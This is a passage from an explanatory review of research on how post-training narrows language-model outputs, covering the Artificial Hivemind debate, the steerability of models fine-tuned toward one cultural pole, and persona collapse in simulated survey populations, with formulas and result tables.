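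On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost diversity consisted of errors, as in the geometry example. Karouzos and colleagues tested how much by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so it was mostly real narrowing. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first lowered accuracy by up to 32 points and restored almost no variety, so the narrowing doesn't come from the reasoning format.

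### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* is best known for its evidence that using several models instead of one adds less variety than one would hope. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, asked more than 70 models to answer each one 50 times, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

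In one study's lead example, 25 models answered a request for a metaphor about time. Their 1,250 answers formed two clusters when plotted, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the original study's example, baseline and conclusion about remedies. They asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver; some answers gave several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used anything to do with weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics.

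The two-cluster description was wrong and the topic was a favourable choice. But the correction hardly makes the models look more original, because answers are more concentrated around one dominant metaphor than around two. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the answers are concentrated, but argue that a long tail of rarer metaphors already exists and that a prompt could therefore draw it out.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more damaging objection is to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated questions. Those answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any sensible answers to the same question will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They estimated this in two ways from the original study's answers, and the typical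 similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

In the original study, 61.2% of same-question pairs scored above 0.8 under one sampling method, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share under the stricter baseline. A real effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests. The stricter baseline may be too strict, because it comes from models' answers, and any style that all models share when writing about a given topic would raise it.

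### What prompting can change

The 61.2% comes from a test of min-p sampling, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety. It left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version of *Artificial Hivemind* that concludes from this that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". A milder version calls methods applied when the model is in use an important part of the solution, but says they leave too much to users. The failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about every alternative to retraining. In an earlier reanalysis of human ratings from min-p's inventors, Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign that the method increases diversity.

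They then tested five rewordings of the metaphor request. The one with the strongest effect told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this wording, a measure of how many independent directions the answers varied along rose by 66% within each model and by 175% across all models together. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

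This shows that prompting can make answers less alike, but not that it produces more ideas. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers too unclear to classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not measure quality, so we can't tell whether a poet persona produces fresh metaphors or merely odd ones.

### Are people any more varied?

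Neither study compared models with people. "Time is a river" is an old metaphor, and many human writers might use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they left them out.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from people and from 23 models to the same prompts in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Models were significantly more repetitive than people in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. If some of the human answers came from language models, the true gap is probably wider.

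If students who would have written their own answers all ask the same model instead, the similarity of their answers rises from 0.657 to 0.857. It rises about half as much, to 0.750, if each student uses a different model. The study is good evidence that language models are less varied than people on open-ended prompts. It doesn't show that preference training is the reason, because it compares finished models with people, not with earlier stages of the same models. Jiang and colleagues also leave the cause open, listing shared training data, alignment, memorization and contamination among the possibilities.

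### Some models are too varied

Models sometimes vary more than people do. Skobelev and colleagues found in survey experiments that three of four small models repeated answers too often, and they also tested the same models on programming problems. They compared how similar each model's programs were to one another in structure with how similar programs by people were, using only human submissions that a checker had accepted. A ratio above 1 means that the model's programs were more alike than people's. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both of Google's Gemma models above 1 and both Qwen models below it.

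A ratio below 1 is called over-dispersion. All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so a finished model's answers are not necessarily less varied than people's. However, the human programs were all correct, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code. Wrong programs can differ in many ways, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from errors.

Skobelev and colleagues explain why the result can go either way. Let $C(p)$ be the chance that two answers drawn from people match, and $C(q)$ the same chance for a model. (For a 60/40 split it is 52%, and for the 98/2 split that training at $\lambda = 0.1$ produces it is about 97%, a ratio of 1.9.) Fine-tuning on limited data introduces random error and bias, both of which push the model's match rate up. But a further term can push it down, when the starting model spreads its probability over answers that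 people rarely give. They also prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

so a model that comes close enough to the human distribution must also be about as varied as people.

The fine-tuning needs a lot of data, though. One Qwen model began close to the human level on surveys, but early fine-tuning made it repeat itself more than twice as often as people do on the US General Social Survey. Every model's median ratio stayed within 10% of the human level only beyond about 3,000 examples. On the programming problems, fine-tuning moved the ratio towards 1 whether it started above or below. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on people's own answers, without rewards or comparisons. They show that fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's answers more alike, but they didn't test whether preference training does.

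### Do viewpoints disappear?

Survey questions come closer to testing for lost viewpoints, because the answer options represent opinions. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% of the probability. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) fine-tuned models to match the values of particular cultures. The number of different options a model chose per question fell from 2.48 to 1.07 for a Gemma model and from 2.66 to 1.06 for a Qwen model, so both almost always gave the same answer to a given question. They became more likely to pick the human majority's choice, but only by 7 and 15 percentage points.

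On one survey question, about how far they trust people of another nationality, most people (53.8%) chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. That option lies between others on the scale, so it is never far from anyone's answer. Like the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, this was supervised fine-tuning, but it reduced variety instead of increasing it.

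Karouzos and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on open-ended questions. In the Think line, semantic diversity fell by 78% on prompts from PRISM. They also used a program to judge whether answers to these prompts contradicted each other. Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. That looks like a loss of viewpoints in Instruct, but contradictions can also come from confusion, and Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether Think's reflect different viewpoints or confusion.

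A model's answers can become more alike without losing viewpoints, because each answer may include more of them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes this pattern in answers that are longer and more similar to one another.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tests the claim about viewpoints most directly. Models trained on deliberately one-sided data showed default collapse under supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and lost some steerability. The effects carried over from multiple-choice training to free-form answers. One-sided data make the effect easy to see, but companies don't typically train the models they release on such data.

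The studies differ both in what they measured and in whether they can say anything about preference training in particular:

| Study | What it measured | Training it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Variety, with contradictions as a rough sign of viewpoints | Each stage separately |
| Jiang and colleagues | Variety within and across models | None (finished models) |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Variety and the number of ideas | None (finished models) |
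| *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* | Variety, compared with people's | None (finished models) |
| Skobelev and colleagues | Variety of survey answers and of code | Supervised fine-tuning |
| *Aligned but Flattened* | Range of survey answers | Supervised fine-tuning |
| *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* | Viewpoints and steerability | Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO on one-sided data |

### Who pays for the amplification?

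None of these studies compares how well a model serves people with minority preferences before and after preference training. The claim that training makes models serve them worse rests mostly on argument. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and argues that a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences will suit only the first group.

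The amplification formula shows how that would affect each group. Suppose people ask without saying which style they like, and the starting model uses both equally often. At $\lambda = 1$, those who prefer directness get it 60% of the time and those who prefer caveats get them 40% of the time, so 52% of all answers suit the person who asked. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the two groups get their preferred style 98% and 2% of the time, and the share of answers that suit the person who asked rises to 60%. The more strongly amplified model is better on average, but almost all of the harm falls on the minority.

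The minority also differs from one preference to the next. The same position paper points out that a user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 40% of users are in the minority on each of these and the three are unrelated, only 6% are in the minority on all three, but 78% are in the minority on at least one and would want something about the default answer changed.

Users can avoid much of this harm by asking for what they want, as long as the model can still comply after training. Someone who prefers caveats, for example, only has to type a request for them.

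## Can a model trained toward one view still be steered to another?

How much it helps to ask for a different answer depends on how reliably the model complies. Suppose a model's default answer suits a share $d$ of users. Of the rest, a share $a$ say what they want, and the model does what they say a fraction $s$ of the time. The share of users who get an answer that suits them is then

$$d + (1-d)\,a\,s.$$

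Suppose the default suits half of all users and everyone else states their view. A model that complies 90% of the time then serves 95% of people, while one that complies 10% of the time serves 55%. A narrow default is a minor problem if the model usually complies, because users or developers can fix it by supplying the right context, but context hardly helps if the model rarely does.

The formula separates two kinds of damage that training might do. One is default collapse, in which a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one view. The other is a loss of steerability, the ability to enact a view faithfully when told to.

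### Training on one side of a question

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer designed the experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* to tell the two apart. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question's two answers represent opposite ends, or poles, of a dimension.

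For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, making twelve runs per setup. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They kept every question about work and family out of the training data, along with a third of the questions on other topics. At checkpoints throughout training, they tested three things on these unseen questions:

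- **Default.** The model gets a neutral question. How often does it prefer the trained pole's answer?
- **Steering.** The prompt describes one pole and tells the model to answer accordingly, then does the same for the other pole. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both instructions.
- **Recognition.** The prompt describes a pole and asks which answer fits it better. Again, the model has to be right about both poles.

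Under these rules, a model that ignores its instructions scores zero for steering, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

Under supervised fine-tuning, all three models came to choose the trained pole on nearly every question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability took longer to disappear. The table shows Llama-3.1's results during training, averaged over its twelve runs. A language model scored the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully favors the trained pole (for defaults) or the requested pole (for steering).

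| Training steps | Steerable questions, multiple choice | Default, free text | Following the opposing view, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

The results were almost the same on work and family questions, so the models had learned a general leaning and not just a list of answers.

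The leaning carried over to free text, but free-text steering declined later and less than multiple-choice steering. After 1,314 steps, Llama picked the trained pole's answer on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever view it was told to take, but its free text still leaned towards the opposing view when it was asked to take that view. GPT-4.1 mini also remained steerable in free text until the last two checkpoints. Someone who asks a chatbot to write the case for a view would therefore notice a much smaller loss than one would expect from the 0.9% figure.

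The DPO runs show most clearly that a model with a narrow default can still be steerable. Defaults collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\lambda = 2$ and fell below 25% at $\lambda = 0.05$. A developer who looked only at default answers would have seen little difference between these models.

With RLHF, the default also depended on the penalty $\lambda$. The final models chose the trained pole 52% of the time at $\lambda = 0.2$, 69% at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 90% at $\lambda = 0.02$. The penalty matters this much because the reward models usually scored the two answers between 0.1 and 0.5 points apart, and under the amplification formula a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 4.5 at $\lambda = 0.2$ but by about 3 million at $\lambda = 0.02$.

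Dissent in the preference data made surprisingly little difference until the labels were almost evenly split. At the weakest penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$, the default reached 92% with unanimous labels, 93% with a quarter of them reversed, and 70% with 45% reversed.

As with DPO, multiple-choice steerability fell faster under RLHF when $\lambda$ was small. Free-text steerability instead fell as training got longer, and its final score was lower at $\lambda = 0.1$ (4.31) than at $\lambda = 0.001$ (5.38). This is probably because the penalty covered only the two listed answers. A large $\lambda$ kept the balance between those two close to the starting model's but didn't constrain the rest of the model's behaviour. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the final models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters combined, and the judge rejected about 31% of their free-text answers as malformed. Some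 of the lost steerability in these runs may therefore reflect general damage to the models.

The supervised fine-tuning result is better supported. Six of the twelve final Llama models still put at least 80% of their probability on the two letters, and steerability was below 1% in those six too.

### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but doesn't give that answer. The recognition measure is meant to distinguish the two. In the Llama runs, recognition fell from 76% to 11%, and it failed on most of the questions where steering failed. The model much less often recognized the right answer but didn't give it. Dierking and colleagues conclude that most of the lost steerability comes from the model's inability to identify the fitting answer.

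They then tried to repair this by fine-tuning the fully trained Llama models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a small number of updates and ended at 94% and 95%. The models still chose the originally trained pole by default 90% of the time, though this varied between runs and fell to 35% in one of the twelve. Free-text steering also recovered, to slightly above its level in the untrained model, but 13% of answers were now malformed. If this works on larger models, a developer could keep a chosen default and restore access to other views with little further training.

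The evidence that recognition training helps restore steering is stronger than the evidence that steering failed because the models could no longer recognize the other view. The recognition and steering prompts both give a description of a pole, a question and two answers, and differ only in the task. A model that has learned to pick one kind of answer whenever it sees such a question will fail both tests, even if it has forgotten nothing. The free-text results suggest that this happened to some extent, because the same models could still argue for the view they supposedly failed to recognize. Recognition training rewards a model for reading the description before it chooses, which steering also requires. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from this similarity.

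The paper's figures also show that a model can follow a view without passing the recognition test. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but passed recognition on only 76%, so it must have followed both views on at least 12% of questions while failing to recognize them. The gap was larger in a replication with political survey questions from the Pew Research Center, where the two views were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model was steerable on 46% of these questions and passed recognition on 13%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering fails because recognition fails. Recognition training still helped, raising steerability to 66%.

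A cleaner experiment would word the two tasks differently, or train recognition in one format and test steering in another.

### How steerable are released models?

Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided data so that they could attribute any loss of steerability to it. They also ran each configuration only once, mostly on small or older models. Released models learn from far more varied data, including many examples of following unusual instructions, which might help them stay steerable.

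*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares the released instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with their base models. Each model saw a few examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and had to predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability that also included examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons.

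The loss in accuracy was often small, though. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the tuned model was far too sure of its guesses, and the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. This overconfidence matters a lot for simulating a population, but less for a user who sees only the top answer. The comparison also covers all training after pretraining, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from preference training.

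Steering worked better in tests that gave newer models explicit instructions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as security and personal freedom in a debate over mass surveillance. The models answered neutrally, as someone on one side, and as someone on the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the average answer moved in the expected direction for both sides. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern everything. In all 20 cases, that value rose to first place out of ten, including power, which had previously ranked ninth for one model and last for the other.

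This is an easier test than the one Llama failed. An average can move the right way even if the model ignores the instruction on many questions, whereas Dierking and colleagues required success in both directions on the same question. Still, the average gap between the two sides was 2.46 points on a six-point scale, much too large for models that mostly ignore instructions.

Models differ a good deal in how easily they can be steered. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to embrace or reject each of 32 values, either slightly or strongly. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 and Gemma 3 moved a long way in both directions (although Gemma 3 was also the judge). Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 moved much less, and hardly at all when told to reject benevolence or concern for all people. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that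 Gemma 3 was easy to steer between government power and individual rights in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages but not others.

Developers may intend this kind of resistance. They might want a model that won't argue against benevolence, and a test that counts every refusal as lost steerability would score that safeguard as a defect. They have less obvious reason to want the safeguard to depend on the language.

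Real users also hold more than one value. When Kim and colleagues gave models targets for five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target dominated the answer. Values the models were supposed to reject mostly weakened instead of reversing. A model can therefore be highly steerable on one value and still serve a user's full set of preferences badly.

Where steering is weak, the requested view may still be within reach. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen an instruction while the model is writing, without any retraining. They run the model twice at each step, once with the custom instruction and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant", and combine the scores for each possible next token:

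$$z = z_{\text{custom}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{custom}} - z_{\text{default}}).$$

Suppose a model gives answer B 10% of the time by default and 40% of the time when told to favour it. The instruction multiplies the odds of B by 6. Setting $\alpha = 1$ multiplies them by 6 again, which brings B to 80%, and $\alpha = 2$ brings it to 96%. If the instruction doesn't change the scores, raising $\alpha$ has no effect.

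On a benchmark of steering by persona, five open models scored between 0.60 and 0.83 out of 1 when the prompt contained one statement about the persona. Amplification at $\alpha = 2$ raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91, but it also made four of the five models worse at following precise instructions about format. Supplying five statements without amplification worked at least as well, with scores between 0.85 and 0.93.

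How a developer asks for a view matters as well. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models. They mentioned a country in three ways: as the user's home, as the home of a person the model should answer as, or as the home of someone whose answer it should predict. For GPT-5.4, the average distance from the country's real answers was 0.34 with no country mentioned and also 0.34 when the user came from there. It fell to 0.31 when the model played a person from the country and to 0.27 when it predicted one. (Each model gave a single answer, so the distance can't reach zero. If 62% of a country says yes, even the best single answer is 0.38 away.)

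Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B were also better at predicting what people in a country think than at answering as one of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well at both. So three of the four models had more information about people's views than their role-played answers reflected.

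## Does imitating each person more faithfully produce a realistic population?

A researcher who can get a model to answer as one person can also have it answer as a thousand different people and treat the results as a survey. The evidence on whether this works comes from simulating people rather than serving them. A simulation should give the answer a person would give, mistakes included, even where an assistant should give that person a more useful one.

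The results still matter for pluralistic alignment, because they test whether a model that does well on each person separately also does well on the population. Developers also test systems on simulated users, as Ding and colleagues did when they tested their labelling method on invented personas. If simulated users are less varied than real people, a system tested on them will seem to cover more of the population than it does.

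### Persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term **persona collapse** for when a model given many different personas produces a population less varied than real people. They built 1,144 personas by randomly combining values of 26 attributes and removing combinations that made no sense, such as a five-year-old accountant. The attributes included age, country, politics, hobbies and a level (low, neutral or high) on each of five personality traits. Eight models then took a 44-question personality test as each persona, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions. The researchers compared the personality test answers with those of 2,058 real people in the United States.

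Each set of 44 answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population is a cloud of points. Three measures describe the cloud.

**Coverage** is the share of real people who have a simulated persona nearby, where "nearby" means no further away than that person's $k$-th closest fellow human:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\min_i \|x^h_j - x^g_i\| \le r_k(x^h_j)\Big\}.$$

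Here $x^h_j$ is a real person, $x^g_i$ is a simulated persona, $N_h$ is the number of real people, and $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th closest real person. This Coverage measures resemblance to people's answers, not how well a model serves those people.

**Uniformity** measures how evenly the personas are spread, using a statistic from ecology:

$$H = \frac{\sum_t u_t}{\sum_t u_t + \sum_t v_t}.$$

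Each $u_t$ is the distance from a random location to the nearest persona, and each $v_t$ is the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest neighbour. $H$ is about 0.5 when the personas are scattered at random. It approaches 1 when they form tight clusters, because personas then have close neighbours while most random locations are far from any persona.

**Complexity** estimates how many independent directions the personas vary in. For a point $x$ whose $\ell$-th nearest neighbour is at distance $r_\ell$, it is

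$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, most of the $k$ neighbours are almost as far away as the last one, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high.

The table shows the personality test results. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the personas' assigned trait levels and their test scores. The trait gap is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores of the "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread within each group.

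| Population | Fidelity | Trait gap ($d$) | Coverage | Uniformity ($H$) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | – | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
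| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to the human figures on all three measures. Qwen3-4B had the best Coverage, but its personas varied in only about half as many directions as people do. The gaps in Coverage are a little smaller than they look because the formula always gives 1.00 to a sample compared with itself. A fresh sample of 1,144 people would score about 0.89 if $k$ were 5.

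When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, Coverage and Complexity rose only slightly, and the personas became more clustered.

How badly a model collapsed also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the neutral answer 84% of the time on the personality test but used the widest range of answers on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, and on 17 of the 131 dilemmas it gave the same answer for every persona. The dilemmas have no human comparison, though, and the prompt told each persona to judge as an impartial observer, which may have encouraged agreement.

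### Why a fidelity score can reward caricature

Every model with fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap above 6. Part of the reason is that a rank correlation looks only at the order of the scores. Suppose there are six personas, two at each level of a trait, and the test scores them from 1 to 5:

| Simulated population | Low | Neutral | High | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels overlap | 2.6, 3.2 | 2.9, 3.6 | 3.4, 3.9 | 0.72 |
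| Levels far apart | 1.2, 1.6 | 2.8, 3.2 | 4.4, 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Everyone at a level is identical | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 1.00 |

The first population looks most like real people, since a fairly reserved person can still score above an average one on a given test. But overlap between the groups lowers the population's score, and a model can remove that overlap by pushing the groups towards opposite ends of the scale. A population with no individual differences within a level gets the perfect score.

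Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with the gaps between ordinary groups of people, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5. That makes the exaggeration look worse than it is, because the researchers told these personas to be high or low on the trait. A fairer comparison would divide real people into thirds by their own scores. If the trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a $d$ of about 4. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still more than three times that.

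Xiao and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. Their figures support a trade-off between fidelity and realistic trait gaps, but not between fidelity and Coverage, since Qwen3-32B had the highest fidelity and the second-highest Coverage.

Lowering fidelity does not make the population realistic either. MiniMax-M2-Her followed its personas least and had the smallest trait gap, but its Coverage of 0.06 was the worst of all. Its answers varied in more directions than people's do, so it would have looked like the richest simulation by Complexity alone, but most of that variety fell outside the range of real answers. In its self-introductions, only about 17% of the variation in style came from differences between personas, and the rest was chance variation between attempts at the same persona.

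Training models specifically to play characters lowered Coverage. It fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, the same model fine-tuned on literary characters. In a second comparison, Coverage fell from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning on personas and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. (The researchers trained the middle model themselves to approximate HER-32B's first stage.) Fidelity didn't improve in either case, so these results show that training for role-play can narrow a population without improving the imitation, but not that better imitation narrows it.

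### Base models, proprietary models and real respondents

The study included no large proprietary models. It also included no base models, so it can't show how much of the collapse comes from post-training. Its human reference sample was entirely American, while its personas came from several countries. Xiao and colleagues think this makes their estimate of collapse conservative, because a more varied reference would be harder to cover. But the mismatch could also exaggerate the collapse, since even a perfect simulation of randomly assembled people from several countries might not resemble a sample of Americans.

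*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested both missing kinds of model and matched each simulated answer to a real person's. For 10,000 answers from 12 countries, the models read a short description of a World Values Survey respondent and predicted that person's answer. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers for each question in each country. A ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

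The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22, meaning its answers varied slightly too much. Supervised fine-tuning cut the ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy only from 50.3% to 51.2%. Later preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed the ratio. Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's answers. Proprietary models' answers also varied too little, with ratios of 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4, 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

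Ziaei also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the survey, using DPO. Accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while the ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was only 0.11 in Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 in the rich Western countries. Although the simulated population became narrower, it matched the real one better overall. The Wasserstein distance to the real answers fell from 0.69 to 0.55 because the predictions were closer to the right place on the scale.

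### Why good guesses vary too little

Some loss of variety is a normal result of predicting individuals from limited information. Suppose a simulation gets the average answer right, its guesses have a correlation of $r$ with people's real answers, and their standard deviation is $s$ times the real one. The mean squared error, as a multiple of the variance of real answers, is

$$1 + s^2 - 2rs.$$

The error is smallest when $s = r$. If the correlation is 0.2, the most accurate guesses have only a fifth of the human spread, and their error is 0.96. Widening them to the full human spread raises the error to 1.6. If the correlation is 0.8, the same change raises the error only from 0.36 to 0.40. Better information about each person reduces the conflict between individual accuracy and realistic spread, and perfect information removes it. The earlier yes-or-no example had the same conflict, since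 always giving the most likely answer matched more individuals but got the population's split wrong.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with conventional supervised models, including a random forest, and found that all of them lost variance. The language models' variance ratios ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, compared with 0.72 for the random forest. The language models predicted individuals less accurately, but the spread of their predictions was often more realistic.

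For most questions, current models are far from having enough information. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.20, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the outcomes. The twins' accuracy, measured by distance on the answer scale, was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for twins built from 14 demographic facts and 73.4% for a model with no information about the person.

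At a correlation of 0.20, we should expect a system that gives its best guess to produce too little variety. Sampling answers instead restores a realistic spread only if the model accurately estimates how likely each person is to give each answer. Raising the sampling temperature is not enough. In Ziaei's survey-trained model, switching from the single most likely answer to ordinary sampling changed fewer than 4% of the predictions, because the model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer each time.

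### When individual accuracy and population match diverge

In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models increasing amounts of information about each person. At each step, they measured how many individual answers the model got right and the total variation distance between the simulated and real populations. Three of their four tasks came from established surveys, and the fourth came from Chinese social media posts about a corporate scandal.

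In 26% of the steps (18 of 69), one measure improved while the other got worse. In one such step, a large Qwen model received more facts about respondents to a question on immigration, and its individual accuracy rose by about 9%. But it already chose "quite good" too often, and now it chose it more often still:

| Effect of immigration | Real answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
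| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

"Quite good" is a common answer, so choosing it more often can correct some individual guesses while making the totals less accurate. The opposite happened in the social media task. After receiving more of each person's posts, the same model got about 5% fewer individuals right, but its totals moved closer to the real ones because it labelled fewer people as amused bystanders.

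The two measures usually moved together, though. If they were unrelated, they would have disagreed in about half the steps. Some of the disagreements were also small enough to be noise. Still, a developer can't assume that a gain on one means a gain on the other. As in *The Chameleon's Limit*, simulating more people eventually had little effect. The distance to the real population stopped falling at about 50 to 100 simulated people, because extra people reduce random error but not a model's systematic leanings.

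A simulation can also match the population's overall answers while being wrong about which groups hold which views. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) divided survey respondents into up to 687 demographic groups and tested whether the groups that differed most in the survey also differed most in the simulation. Across 164 tests of models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the median rank correlation between the survey differences and the simulated ones was only 0.06, even though the median accuracy for each group was 0.83 out of 1. In 157 of the tests, predicting the same average distribution of answers for every group was at least as accurate as the simulation. Some models exaggerated the differences between groups, but mostly the wrong differences.

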